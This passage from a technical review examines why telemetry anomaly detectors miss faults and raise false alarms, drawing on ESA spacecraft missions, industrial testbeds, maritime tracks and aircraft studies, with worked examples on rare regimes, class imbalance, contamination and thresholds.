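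Pinet and colleagues found that every WADI attack shows up in at least one channel, while Apartsin and Aperstein found difficult windows on WADI. Both findings can be true because Pinet and colleagues judged whole attacks, whereas Apartsin and Aperstein judged separate windows. Some difficult windows come from the start or end of an attack, when the readings have hardly changed, so a detector could miss them and still find the attack. The eight datasets that Pinet and colleagues examined did not include HAI.

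A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee useful alarms. On HAI's difficult windows, even with the threshold that worked best on the test data, LatAD's F1 was 0.364 and the plain autoencoder's was 0.340. The difference would be small for an operator.

All the faults were staged attacks on testbeds, so the study has no data on worn bearings or ageing sensors. Apartsin and Aperstein trained one configuration per dataset and developed the channel grouping on the same three datasets they used for testing. They say the method needs testing on other systems before anyone treats its gains as established.

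### Whether density solves the problem

Bouman and Heskes doubt that scoring density in the latent space always works, although Apartsin and Aperstein cite them as a reason to do it. An autoencoder compresses many different inputs to the same position in that space, so an abnormal input can land among normal ones. Bouman and Heskes also found that anomalies can go undetected where two normal groups border each other there.

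In the two-channel example, latent density and reconstruction error each detect an anomaly that the other misses. The network compresses each reading to its position on the line, which is the same for (2, 8) as for the normal reading (5, 5). Latent density therefore cannot flag (2, 8), but the reconstruction error of 9 does. The reading (100, 100) has zero reconstruction error, but latent density flags it because its position is far from any normal reading.

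Results from LatAD's own network support using both reconstruction error and latent scores, with care. When Apartsin and Aperstein scored the difficult windows by reconstruction error alone, the AUROC was 0.475 on WADI, 0.695 on HAI and 0.965 on SWaT. With latent density alone it was 0.694, 0.802 and 0.952, which is better on WADI and HAI but slightly worse on SWaT. Adding the two kinds of score together can make detection worse. In one model trained on WADI, adding reconstruction error to a latent score lowered its AUROC from 0.663 to 0.494.

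LatAD therefore uses reconstruction error only if it stays stable on normal data held back from fitting. Reconstruction error passed this check on HAI, where using it raised the AUROC from 0.801 to 0.820, and on SWaT, where the AUROC rose from 0.947 to 0.960, but it failed on WADI and was left out. The check uses no faulty data, so an operator could run it too, but three datasets are too few to show that it is usually right.

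Some faults may be undetectable from the telemetry in one window alone. In a minority of WADI's difficult windows, the attack causes dips of two or three standard deviations on a few channels, no larger than normal noise. None of the detectors could distinguish these windows from normal ones while keeping false alarms low. Apartsin and Aperstein suggest comparing the readings with a physical model of the plant but have not yet tried this.

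## Why do they raise alarms when nothing is wrong?

A detector trained on normal data raises an alarm when telemetry looks unusual, and healthy machines often produce unusual telemetry, for example when they start up, manoeuvre or age, or when their sensors skip readings. False alarms are most likely during the kinds of normal operation that the training data cover least well.

### Rare operating regimes

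Suppose a healthy machine produces 100,000 windows of telemetry, 99,000 from steady running and 1,000 from start-ups. If an engineer sets the detector's threshold to flag the most unusual 1% of this normal data, it will flag 1,000 windows. If start-ups look least like the rest, those will be the start-up windows.

| | Steady running (99,000 windows) | Start-up (1,000 windows) | Overall false-alarm rate |
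|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups score highest | 0 false alarms | 1,000 false alarms | 1% |
| Unusual windows occur evenly | 990 false alarms | 10 false alarms | 1% |

Both rows have the same overall false-alarm rate, but the detector in the first row is useless during start-up because it raises an alarm whether or not the machine is faulty. In a test that included start-up faults, it would even appear to detect all of them. Only a separate false-alarm rate for each regime reveals the problem.

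The overall rate also depends on how much time a machine spends in each regime, because it is the average of the regimes' rates weighted by time. A detector that flags every start-up and nothing else has a false-alarm rate of 1% on this machine, but 10% on one that spends a tenth of its time starting up.

Start-ups are likely to get the highest anomaly scores because of how a neural network is trained. It learns by reducing its average error over all windows. If start-ups make up 1% of windows, cutting their error by 50 units lowers the average by 0.5, about as much as cutting the error on steady running by 0.5. A small network will therefore tend to fit steady running closely and start-ups poorly.

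Real machines can have many regimes of very unequal size. Apartsin and Aperstein clustered the normal data from each of the WADI, HAI and SWaT testbeds. By a standard statistical criterion, the best number of clusters was 22 to 25 for each testbed, and a few clusters held most of the data.

### Scoring against the nearest regime

Some detectors model the regimes explicitly, with one bell-shaped cluster for each. A mixture model adds the clusters together:

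p(z) = Σ π_c N(z | μ_c, σ_c²).

As in the previous section, *z* is a window's position and the anomaly score is −log p(z). π_c is the share of training windows in regime *c*, and N is that regime's bell curve, with centre μ_c and spread σ_c.

This score penalises windows for belonging to a rare regime. For a window well inside one regime and far from the others, only one term of the sum matters, so the score is approximately −log π_c − log N(z | μ_c, σ_c²). With natural logarithms, −log π_c is 0.01 for a regime with 99% of the windows and 4.6 for a regime with 1%. If steady running is the common regime, start-up is the rare one, and both have the same spread on a single measurement, a start-up window at the centre of its regime gets about the same score as a steady-running window three standard deviations from the centre of its own.

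Apartsin and Aperstein therefore include a score that ignores π_c and uses only the regime that fits the window best:

s(z) = −max_c log N(z | μ_c, σ_c²).

The table shows both scores for the example, with the threshold again set to reject 1% of normal windows. The last column is for a fault during steady running that produces readings just like those of a start-up.

| Score | Start-ups flagged | Steady running flagged | Faults resembling a start-up flagged |
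|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 77% | 0.23% | 77% |
| Nearest regime | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Nearest-regime scoring solves the start-up problem, but it also makes the detector miss almost every fault that looks like a start-up. For example, a pump that loses pressure in the middle of a production run might look like a start-up. The detector can't tell the two apart from the readings in one window, so it has to treat them alike.

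Rare regimes also keep some disadvantages under this method. A regime with a wide spread has a bell curve that is lower at its centre, which raises the anomaly score. Doubling the spread adds 0.69 per dimension, or 6.9 over ten dimensions, which is more than the 4.6 that rarity added in the example. Start-ups probably vary more than steady running, so they could still score high. A regime also needs enough training examples to get its own cluster.

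Apartsin and Aperstein write that scoring against the nearest regime keeps start-ups and rare manoeuvres from triggering operator alerts, but they did not measure false alarms by regime. Their detector, LatAD, adds the nearest-regime score to a mixture score, so rarity still raises a window's anomaly score. On the difficult attack windows described in the previous section, the nearest-regime score alone had a slightly lower AUROC than the mixture score alone: 0.665 against 0.694 on WADI, 0.797 against 0.802 on HAI, and 0.922 against 0.952 on SWaT.

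They designed a further check for windows that fall between regimes, which they consider the dangerous misses. It adds small random changes to a window's position and counts how often the nearest regime stays the same. The check treats a window as suspicious if its nearest regime keeps changing and lowers its score if the regime stays the same. It never activated in their tests, because only about 5% of normal windows had an uncertain regime. It would not help with a fault that closely resembles a start-up, since the nearest regime would stay the same and the fault's score would fall.

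Alcarria and colleagues compare each window with its neighbours instead. Their detector for ESA's Mission 2, whose normal data fall into well-separated regimes, measures whether a window lies in a sparser area than the windows around it. This measure doesn't penalise a window in a rare regime if its neighbours are equally spread out. It makes up 70% of the score, and the distance to the nearest regime's centre makes up the rest.

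The detector still flagged about 20% of normal readings on Mission 2, compared with 2% for the reconstruction network the team used on Mission 1. About 90% of its alarms on Mission 2 overlapped a labelled event, so some alarms must have been very long. Regimes may explain part of the difference between the missions, but the detectors also differed. The team also retrained each month only on the previous month's data, so any regime that had not occurred in that month was new to the detector.

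### Events that engineers planned

Rare nominal events make up 613 of the 644 labelled events in Mission 2. Some result from commands, such as switching a device on or off, while others, such as eclipses, happen without one but are also expected.

If a detector found all 361 events in the test half of Mission 2 and raised no other alarms, only nine of its alarms (2.5%) would be for faults. Engineers would forgive the first alarm for each class of rare nominal event, but Kotowski and colleagues sorted all the events in this mission into 32 classes, so engineers would forgive at most 32 of the 613 alarms.

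Forecasting detectors have particular trouble with commanded events. An engineer on the ground decides when to command a reset, so the telemetry beforehand looks normal. The network predicts that the signal will continue as before, and the error jumps when the reset happens. A larger network or more past readings would therefore not help. A network could learn the timing of regular events, but Mission 2 has no obvious periodicity.

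Szego (2026) found the same limit in the bachelor's thesis *Transferable Deep Learning for Multivariate Spacecraft Telemetry Anomaly Detection*. Some of the networks detected nearly every event, but false alarms on rare nominal events caused by commands lowered their precision.

One remedy is to let engineers mark an event as harmless so that the detector ignores similar ones. ESA (2024) listed this ability among the requirements for a detector that learns from only a few examples. Such a detector should need only one example of a manoeuvre or eclipse to stop flagging others like it. None of the 20 algorithms that Kotowski and colleagues shortlisted for their benchmark can do this explicitly. They proposed a test that does not penalise the first alarm for a new kind of event and counts every later alarm for that kind as false, but they did not run it.

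A detector that learns to ignore an event by its appearance runs the same risk as one that uses nearest-regime scoring, because a fault can look like a harmless event that followed a command. The detector needs the command record to tell the two apart.

### Commands and context as inputs

The command record is often available, and Allegrini and Pompei note that commands often coincide with abrupt but harmless changes in the signal. The record is not easy to use, however. The detector that Hundman and colleagues built for NASA took commands as input, but only as zeros and ones showing which spacecraft module had received a command, so the network had no information about what the command was for.

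Kotowski and colleagues gave each high-priority command its own input signal, which is one when the command executes and zero otherwise. On all the monitored channels of Mission 2, both neural networks that received these inputs were less precise than principal component analysis, which received no commands.

Commands may still be useful despite these results. The team did not run the same network with and without them, and the scoring could not have shown the benefit. The main scores count rare nominal events as targets, so a detector that used the commands to stay silent during a planned reset would lose recall. The scores for anomalies alone ignore alarms during rare nominal events, so staying silent would not improve them either.

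Commands are also so frequent that a detector cannot rule out a fault just because a command came before it. The Mission 2 record contains 1.9 million command executions over 3.5 years, slightly more than one a minute. Almost every fault will have followed some command, so a detector has to learn which commands affect which channels, and how. ESA removed the names of commands and channels before publishing the data, so researchers cannot match them by name. A forecasting network that uses only past inputs also receives each command after the spacecraft has executed it, which may be too late if the reaction is immediate. The mission plan would give earlier notice.

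*Machine learning-driven Anomaly Detection and Forecasting for Euclid Space Telescope Operations* (2024) lists operational context, such as spacecraft events and the mission timeline, as a core component its method still lacked. It suggests that linking anomalies to the activity of science instruments could help explain them.

*TARD* (2025) describes a detector for industrial systems that treats control settings separately from sensor readings. The detector assumes that a change in the settings does not necessarily mean a fault, and adapts to the change as a new operating condition. This should reduce false alarms when an operator changes a setpoint. But control systems also change settings in response to faults. If a controller opens a valve further to make up for a leak, a detector that adapts to the new valve setting may learn to treat the leak as normal.

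The clearest measurement of context's effect comes from a study of shipping. In *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Jeon and Kim (2026) looked for abnormal detours in ships' tracks through the Bass Strait, off southern Australia. A detour that can be suspicious in calm weather may be sensible in a storm, but storms are rare in the training data.

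They trained a network on normal voyages to predict each ship's next movement, then tested ways of adding wave height, wind speed and wind direction. The simplest appended the weather to the other inputs. Another used it to rescale and shift the network's internal values. Two versions added a gate that controls how much of this adjustment to use, and in one of them the gate becomes closer to all-or-nothing as the weather becomes rarer. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

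| Use of weather data | False-alarm rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.401 | 0.782 | 0.524 |
| Appended to the inputs | 0.112 | 0.402 | 0.755 | 0.520 |
| Rescales internal values | 0.098 | 0.477 | 0.798 | 0.577 |
| Rescales, with a gate | 0.108 | 0.450 | 0.845 | 0.582 |
| Rescales, with a gate that depends on rarity | 0.097 | 0.474 | 0.826 | 0.595 |

Simply appending weather data barely helped. The best version cut false alarms by about a fifth, to a rate of 0.097, but rescaling without a gate did almost as well, at 0.098. The rates varied by 0.03 to 0.04 from run to run.

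Kim, Jeon and Kim also compared the fifth of voyages with the rarest weather with the rest. Their best version had a false-alarm rate of 0.092 in rare weather and 0.098 otherwise, so rare weather did not cause extra false alarms. Its F1 was lower in rare weather (0.547 against 0.604), probably because it missed more detours. Without the gate, F1 was 0.513 in rare weather and 0.587 otherwise.

The experiment is only a rough guide to machine telemetry. The detours were artificial, and each moved part of a voyage two degrees (roughly 170 km) east. Even so, the best version flagged about one normal voyage in ten. The test had one abnormal voyage for every ten normal ones. If only one voyage in 1,000 were abnormal, precision would be below 1%, by the formula in the first section.

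### Data gaps and changing sampling rates

Spacecraft channels report at irregular intervals, but most detectors expect evenly spaced readings, so software usually fills the gaps by repeating the last known value. At one reading every 30 seconds, a five-minute gap becomes a flat line of about ten identical values, often followed by a jump. This can look like a frozen sensor, so the detector may raise an alarm.

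In Mission 1's training data, the sampling rate changed rapidly on three days, leaving small gaps in six channels. Many algorithms flagged these gaps as anomalies, but Kotowski and colleagues had left them unlabelled because engineers expect sampling rates to vary. The researchers blame noise and varying sampling rates for the huge number of false alarms from the simpler detectors and one of the neural networks on this mission.

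None of the 20 shortlisted algorithms handles irregular sampling. The team sees promise in transformers, a type of neural network that can take the time of each reading as an input. They tried two existing transformer detectors with default settings, but neither gave reasonable results, and the code for both assumed evenly spaced data.

Longer losses of contact, which can come from problems with ground equipment, can also trigger alarms. Mission 3 alone has 397 such gaps. By default, a detector should not raise an alarm for them.

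### Ageing and seasons

The false alarms caused by a start-up end when the start-up does. But aging may permanently change a machine's normal readings, and the detector can then keep raising false alarms until someone updates it.

A small shift in a channel's normal readings is enough to cause many more false alarms. Suppose the readings follow a bell curve, and the detector flags anything more than three standard deviations from the original average. At first, it flags 0.27% of normal readings. If the average drifts by one standard deviation, the rate rises to 2.3%, and after a drift of two it reaches 16%.

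In Mission 1, three groups of channels drifted severely during the last 18 months. The benchmark's detectors trained on the first half of the mission, so they had no examples of the later behaviour. Kotowski and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms the drift caused.

The mission also has a very long seasonal cycle. A detector trained on only part of a cycle may flag the rest as abnormal. Retraining on recent data helps with ageing but can make seasonal false alarms worse, because a model trained only on last month's data has no examples from the same season a year earlier. Engineers can also adjust the threshold as the data drift, as a later section discusses.

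### Many channels

Even a detector that rarely raises false alarms on any one channel can raise many across a whole machine. The table extends the spacecraft section's calculation for independent channels, using the same 0.1% chance of a false alarm per channel in each window. It assumes a new window every half hour, or 48 a day.

| Channels | Windows with a false alarm | Such windows per day | Rate per channel needed to keep the total at 1% |
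|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.3 | 0.17% |
| 58 | 5.6% | 2.7 | 0.017% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 30 | 0.001% |

Assuming that channels err independently is pessimistic. If they always erred together, only 0.1% of windows would contain a false alarm, however many channels there were. Real channels fall between these two cases, probably in part because a manoeuvre disturbs many channels at once. When errors coincide, an engineer has fewer separate alarms to check, but most of them come during manoeuvres, and each may list dozens of channels.

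A detector that combines all channels into one score has a different problem, because every channel's normal noise adds to the total. Suppose the score is the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations, and a fault shifts one channel by five standard deviations. The fault adds 25 to the score on average, so to catch about half of such faults, the threshold must be about 25 above the normal average. A normal window exceeds that threshold about once in 40,000 times with six independent channels, but 28% of the time with 1,000.

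Scoring each channel separately avoids this dilution but requires very strict thresholds. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1% with 1,000 independent channels, each channel can raise a false alarm in only one of every 100,000 windows. With half-hourly windows, each channel produces about 17,500 a year, so it would take nearly six years of normal data to expect one window that extreme.

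## How do scarce faults and the choice of training data change the errors?

Training only on normal data doesn't use the few faults a machine has already had. A supervised classifier uses them, but they make up a tiny share of its data, and with the usual settings it will miss many faults that it could catch with different settings.

### What class imbalance does to a classifier

A classifier estimates the probability that a window is faulty, and software usually raises an alarm when this exceeds 50%. If one window in 1,000 is faulty, the odds are 999 to 1 against a fault before considering the readings. The readings must therefore be 999 times as likely under a fault as under normal operation for the probability to reach 50%. Mild faults rarely provide such strong evidence.

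A cut-off of 50% is right if a missed fault costs the same as a false alarm. If the costs differ, an alarm is the cheaper choice on average when

p(x | fault) / p(x | normal) > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π.

Here x stands for the readings, p(x | fault) is their likelihood when the machine is faulty, and π is the share of windows that are faulty. C_FA and C_miss are the costs of a false alarm and a missed fault. With π = 0.001 and equal costs, the ratio has to exceed 999. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the ratio has to exceed only about 10, so the detector raises an alarm when the probability of a fault given x exceeds about 1%.

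Scarce faults and the choice of training data have a large effect on the errors. Suppose a single measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 in normal operation and 4 during a fault. The table covers 100,000 windows, 100 of them faulty. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

| Alarm when the ratio exceeds | Faults missed, of 100 | False alarms | Total cost if errors cost the same | Total cost if a miss costs 100 times more |
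|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 39.2 | 10 | 49 | 3,930 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 500 | 508 | 1,270 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2,270 | 2,272 | 2,500 |

All three rows use the same detector with different cut-offs. A team that leaves the cut-off at 50% accepts 39 missed faults to avoid a few hundred false alarms, perhaps without considering the choice.

The example assumes that both curves are known. For a machine that has rarely failed, nobody knows p(x | fault). Scoring windows by how rare they are in normal data assumes that a fault is equally likely to produce any readings, so only p(x | normal) matters. A classifier instead estimates the ratio of the two curves from labelled examples, and with very few examples its estimate can be worse than assuming all readings are equally likely under a fault.

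### How many faults are enough

Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, studied when labelled faults become worth using. They generated artificial data with two or ten features, in which healthy examples form three clusters and faulty ones lie on a shell of about 200 small clusters. They trained 14 detectors on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 0.05% to 20% were faulty, and tested each detector on about 40,000 new examples, half of them faulty.

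The detectors fall into three groups. The first group trains only on normal data. The paper calls these detectors unsupervised, although the team removed the faulty examples from their training data and used labels to help choose the settings. Supervised detectors learn from both normal and faulty examples. Hybrid detectors combine the two approaches. One of them, XGBOD, feeds the scores of several unsupervised detectors into decision trees trained on the labels. The table shows which group had the best average AUROC.

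| Faulty examples in training | Two features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | Normal-only | Normal-only |
| 25 to 30 | Normal-only, with one exception | Normal-only |
| 40 | Supervised, or normal-only with 10,000 examples | Hybrid |
| 50 to 80 | Supervised | Hybrid |

The number of faulty examples mattered more than their share of the data. Adding healthy examples rarely made a significant difference.

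Using labels can make a detector worse when there are few of them. The next table gives the AUROC range that covers 95% of the simulations with ten features. An ideal detector, which knows both distributions and scores each example by the ratio in the cost rule, reaches an AUROC of 0.99.

| Detector | 5 faulty in 1,000 | 50 faulty in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, normal-only | 0.954–0.975 | 0.969–0.974 |
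| XGBOD, hybrid | 0.870–0.963 | 0.967–0.981 |
| Support vector machine, supervised | 0.355–0.922 | 0.948–0.975 |

With five labelled faults, the support vector machine sometimes did worse than guessing. With 50, XGBOD was usually slightly ahead, so labels helped only a little in this experiment.

A handful of faults is also too few to choose between detectors. In the two-feature case with 1,000 examples, XGBOD had the best score on held-out training data in 28% of simulations, but it was almost never the best on the test data. The AUROC of the detector that looked best could fall by up to 0.48 on new data. With 10,000 examples, it fell by at most about 0.04.

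The finding about healthy examples probably does not carry over to a machine with many operating regimes. A sample of 1,000 examples easily covers three clusters, but the industrial testbeds in the previous section had more than 20, most of them small. If a regime makes up 0.1% of normal operation, a sample of 1,000 windows has a 37% chance of missing it, while a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include it. Real windows also come in long runs from the same period, so they cover fewer regimes than the same number of independent examples.

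The figure of 30 to 50 faults may not apply to telemetry either. Wheat and colleagues drew each faulty example independently from a highly varied set, whereas 50 windows from one failing bearing are closer to one independent example than to 50. But a detector may need fewer examples if the machine always fails in the same few ways.

### Four faults from real aircraft

An experiment on airliners supports the idea that a few similar faults can be enough. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Semi-Supervised Siamese Network for Complex Aircraft System Fault Detection*, studied the air-conditioning systems of four aircraft over 1,049 flights. Maintenance records showed four flights with outright failures. Experts identified another 90 flights before those failures in which performance had begun to degrade.

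The team's detector is an autoencoder that processes two stretches of data at a time. During training it learns to place two normal stretches close together in its latent space and to push a normal stretch and a faulty one apart. It also learns to rebuild faulty data badly, which training only on normal data does not ensure. The team trained it on the four failure flights and 764 unlabelled flights, which they assumed were normal. They used each failure flight four times to give the failures more influence.

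The counts below follow from the published rates. The test contained the 90 degraded flights and 191 flights assumed to be normal.

| Detector | Uses the four failures | Degraded flights missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, normal-only | No | 24 | 24 |
| Ordinary neural-network classifier | Yes | 19 | 26 |
| Paired autoencoder | Yes | 14 | 8 |

The ordinary classifier gained little from the labels, while the hybrid cut both kinds of error. This agrees with Wheat and colleagues' ten-feature result, although four failures were enough here. But each flight yields 5,000 to 10,000 overlapping windows, so the four failures provided far more than four faulty examples.

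The test was also easier than it looks, because the degraded flights came from the same four aircraft as the failures in the training data and led up to those failures. The detector had therefore already seen the final stage of the faults it had to recognise. Zhu and colleagues also set the threshold to the value that gave the best F1 on the test flights. About a third of those flights were degraded. If only one in 100 were, the same error rates would give the detector a precision of about 17%, against 6% for the normal-only autoencoder.

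A second test, on two aircraft that had supplied no training data, is more convincing. The detector found 20 of 22 faulty flights and raised no false alarms on the other 735. The faults were again in the air conditioning, so the result does not show how the detector would respond to a new kind of fault.

### Labels on spacecraft data

Labelled faults had very different effects in Nguyen and colleagues' tests on the ESA data. The classifier from the first section that missed about 99% of the events on six channels of Mission 1 is a graph attention network. This type of network learns how much weight to give each channel's related channels. Its recall on the six channels was 0.0115, despite a reported accuracy of 0.898. A different network had a slightly lower accuracy on the same channels, 0.887, but a recall of 0.232, about 20 times as high.

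The reported accuracy of 0.898 cannot follow the paper's own definition, which divides events found by the sum of events found, events missed and false alarms. That ratio can never exceed recall, which leaves false alarms out of the denominator, and the reported recall is below 0.898. The figure is probably ordinary accuracy, the share of windows that the network classified correctly. If the precision and recall also count windows, about a tenth of the windows were faulty, and a program that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of 0.897.

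With all the channels of Mission 1 as input, the graph attention network's recall rose to 0.627 and its precision stayed at 0.83. The larger number of labelled faults may be part of the reason. Kotowski and colleagues report 24 anomalies on the six channels and 63 on the full set in the training half of Mission 1. These counts fall on either side of the 30 to 50 that Wheat and colleagues found. With rare nominal events included, the counts are 51 and 105. But the network also received more channels, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

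Results from Mission 2 suggest that the number of labelled events does not by itself determine how well a detector performs. The training half has about 280 labelled events whether the input is eleven channels or all of them, but the best F0.5 of any network was 0.712 on the eleven channels and only 0.279 on all of them. The main reason was that precision fell sharply, as it did for most detectors in the ESA benchmark when channels were added.

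The paper's comparisons are also hard to trust because the graph convolutional network's results for the full Mission 1 and the eleven channels of Mission 2 are identical to four decimal places on all five measures. Two such different tests are unlikely to produce the same figures, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

Several F0.5 scores for the two statistical methods also do not match the precision and recall listed beside them. For example, ECOD, which scores readings by how far they lie in the tails of each channel's distribution, has a precision of 0.188 and a recall of 0.207 on all Mission 2 channels. These give an F0.5 of 0.19, but the paper reports 0.062. By the same calculation, the other statistical method scores 0.21 instead of 0.073, which would put it ahead of two of the three networks. The networks still lead clearly on the full Mission 1 after these corrections.

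### Faults hidden in the normal data

Contamination, the presence of faults in supposedly normal training data, mainly causes missed faults because the detector learns that the faulty behaviour is normal. Nearest-neighbour detectors are vulnerable when the same fault has occurred several times. Wheat and colleagues explain that once the faulty points form a cluster, each has close neighbours and no longer looks unusual.

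Even a simple rule can fail this way. Suppose a channel averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation, and a fault moves the average to 10. An engineer who doesn't know about the fault sets the upper limit at five standard deviations above the average of the training data.

| Share of training readings taken during the fault | Upper limit | Typical fault reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|
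| 0% | 5.0 | Flagged |
| 1% | 7.2 | Flagged |
| 2% | 8.8 | Flagged |
| 3% | 10.2 | Missed |

The faulty readings inflate the standard deviation, which raises the limit until it no longer catches them. A milder fault, with readings around 6, goes undetected once 1% of the data are contaminated. Contamination at these levels is plausible, since engineers labelled about 1.3% of the data points in the training half of Mission 1 as part of events.

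Contamination can do more damage when the threshold is the highest score in the training record, as in the Mercedes-Benz powertrain detector TeVAE. Correia and colleagues held back about 557 unlabelled runs to set this threshold. A single faulty run among them could raise the threshold to that run's score, and the detector would then miss every fault that scored lower. If one run in 1,000 is faulty, the chance that 557 runs include at least one faulty run is 43%.

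These calculations show the mechanism, but the size of the effect in real telemetry remains unclear. Wheat and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the faults. Zhu and colleagues argue that airlines repair faults so promptly that few can remain in the unlabelled flights, but did not measure how many remained or what difference those faults made. Researchers could test the effect directly on ESA's data by training the same detector with the known anomalies removed and again with them left in, then comparing the recall.

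Zhu and colleagues suggest running a first model over its own training data, discarding whatever it flags, and training again. This removes faults that stand out, but it also removes rare normal regimes, which can look just as unusual. The retrained detector would raise false alarms in those regimes. An engineer could avoid this by checking the flagged stretches before discarding them, though this would take some time.

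### How long a record to train on

A longer record contains more of the machine's normal behaviour and past faults, but it may also contain more outdated behaviour. Kotowski and colleagues trained detectors on progressively longer parts of each mission and tested them all on the same later half. The table shows F0.5 on the six-channel subset of Mission 1, with rare nominal events counted as targets.

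| Training record | Anomalies in it | Five-standard-deviation rule | Telemanom-ESA | Telemanom-ESA, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.227 |
| 10 months | 4 | 0.037 | 0.058 | 0.311 |
| 21 months | 5 | 0.104 | 0.122 | 0.776 |
| 42 months | 10 | 0.217 | 0.309 | 0.776 |
| 84 months | 24 | 0.253 | 0.178 | 0.786 |

On Mission 1, most of the pruned detector's improvement came within the first 21 months of training data. On Mission 2, the windowed isolation forest's score rose from 0.020 after one month of data to 0.901 after five, then barely changed. The team concluded that a useful detector needs at least 21 months of data on Mission 1 and five on Mission 2. Other operators can't adopt these figures directly, because the missions' published timelines are stretched.

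Detectors sometimes did worse with more training data. The unpruned Telemanom performed worse when trained on 84 months of data than on 42, and principal components on Mission 2 scored 0.062 with five months and 0.036 with 21. Kotowski and colleagues hypothesise that the spacecraft's behaviour had drifted, so the older data made the detector less accurate.

Faults accumulate too slowly for a classifier to be useful early in a mission. The first month of Mission 2 contains no anomalies. Mission 1's full set of channels has 29 anomalies after 21 months and 40 after 42 months. If about 40 faults were needed, as in the artificial data, a new mission of this kind would have to rely for years on detectors trained only on normal data. By then some of the early faults might no longer resemble new ones.

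Extra healthy data can reduce false alarms even if the network learns nothing from it. In the powertrain tests, TeVAE's false alarms fell as its training record grew, mostly because more runs were held back to set the threshold. If normal runs are interchangeable, a new run's anomaly score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the scores of the *n* held-back runs, so it exceeds the highest of them with probability 1/(*n* + 1).

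| Training record | Runs held back | False alarms expected, in 698 normal runs | False alarms observed, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 349 | 320 |
| 8 hours | 9 | 70 | 110 |
| 64 hours | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| 512 hours | 557 | 1 | 2 |

The formula comes close to the observed counts without using any information about the network or the engine. It also helps reconcile this experiment with that of Wheat and colleagues, who found little benefit from extra healthy examples. They compared detectors by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, and TeVAE's scores also stopped improving after about eight hours of data when judged without a threshold. So once a record covers the machine's regimes, more data mostly helps to place the threshold.

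Longer training records raised the threshold, which also slowed detection. With the threshold set this way, the average delay grew from 299 seconds for eight hours of training data to 418 seconds for 512 hours. Part of this increase comes from the scoring, which counts a missed fault as a delay lasting the whole run.

### Reweighting and repetition

Many teams try to correct class imbalance by giving errors on faulty examples more weight during training. For a classifier that estimates the probabilities perfectly, multiplying the weight of each fault by *w* has the same effect as dividing the required ratio in the cost rule by *w*. The common "balanced" setting gives both classes the same total weight. With one faulty window in 1,000, *w* is 999, which lowers the required ratio from 999 to 1. This ratio corresponds to the last row of the first table, with 2,270 false alarms. Moving the alarm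 cut-off would have had the same effect without retraining, and an engineer could choose the cut-off to suit the actual costs.

Weighting may help a real, imperfect network that would otherwise learn almost nothing from the faults, but the evidence on this is thin. Wheat and colleagues used balanced weights in their support vector machine, which still did very badly with five faults. They warn that reweighted classifiers tend to overfit when there are few examples or many features, memorising the training faults instead of learning what such faults have in common.

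*Triplet Feature Fusion for Equipment Anomaly Prediction* (Yasuno, 2026) used balanced weights in a classifier that predicts anomalies in heating and cooling equipment 30 days ahead. The classifier reached a precision of 0.992 and a recall of 0.926, with false alarms on 0.1% of normal windows. But 11% of the windows were anomalous, a far milder imbalance than in spacecraft telemetry. The false alarm rate fell from 0.6%, which Yasuno credits to giving the classifier the name of each piece of equipment.

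Nguyen and colleagues tried to counter imbalance with weight decay, which keeps a network's internal weights small but does not penalize missed faults any more heavily during training. They applied it to the graph attention network, which then missed almost every event on the six channels.

Oversampling repeats the same faults in the training data, which has much the same effect as weighting them more heavily. Zhu and colleagues tested how often to repeat each fault. Repetition helped when there were two faults, but it was not enough to fix a detector trained on one, and it did not improve results with eight or twelve. Adding different faults worked better. Average precision, a summary of precision over all levels of recall, was around 0.6 with one fault, 0.957 with four and 0.988 with eight. To get beyond four, however, the team had to move degraded flights into the training data, and these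 probably resembled the ones left in the test set.

### Artificial faults

Engineers can also simulate faults or introduce them deliberately, which supplies labelled examples for a machine that has never failed, including examples of faults too dangerous to wait for. In the actuator study by Balaban and colleagues, a network trained partly on simulated sensor faults missed few of them under heavier loads. But the sensor faults in the test came from the same kind of simulation, so the network did not have to cope with differences between artificial and natural faults.

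The main objection to training on artificial or test-rig data is that it may differ from data in real operation. Wheat and colleagues note that some defects are hard to reproduce, and that artificial examples cannot fully replace real ones if the two follow different distributions. Zhu and colleagues doubt that test rigs reflect the varied conditions of flight. Even training on physically real faults did little to help the Siemens motor classifier on a second motor.

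Artificial faults also cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to create, so a classifier trained on them may miss a new kind. Hybrid detectors reduce this risk if they still score how far data depart from normal. Zhu and colleagues' detector does this by adding reconstruction error to the distance from normal flights.

Training sets with artificial faults usually contain a much higher proportion of faults than occurs in service. If half of the training windows are faulty but only one in 1,000 is faulty in service, the classifier's odds of a fault are 999 times too high and must be corrected before they are used to decide whether to raise an alarm. After correction, a window rated 99% likely to be faulty has only about a 9% chance of being faulty. The engineer should ignore it if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, but it should still trigger an alarm if a miss is 100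 times as harmful.

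## How much can thresholds and alarm rules repair?

Engineers can change a detector's threshold, or the rule that turns its scores into alarms, without retraining the model. Most papers on deep-learning detectors use a constant threshold, according to the review *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026). On the six-channel subset of ESA's Mission 1, raising a constant threshold from three to five standard deviations increased the DC-VAE network's precision from 0.002 to 0.063 but reduced its recall from 0.554 to 0.338.

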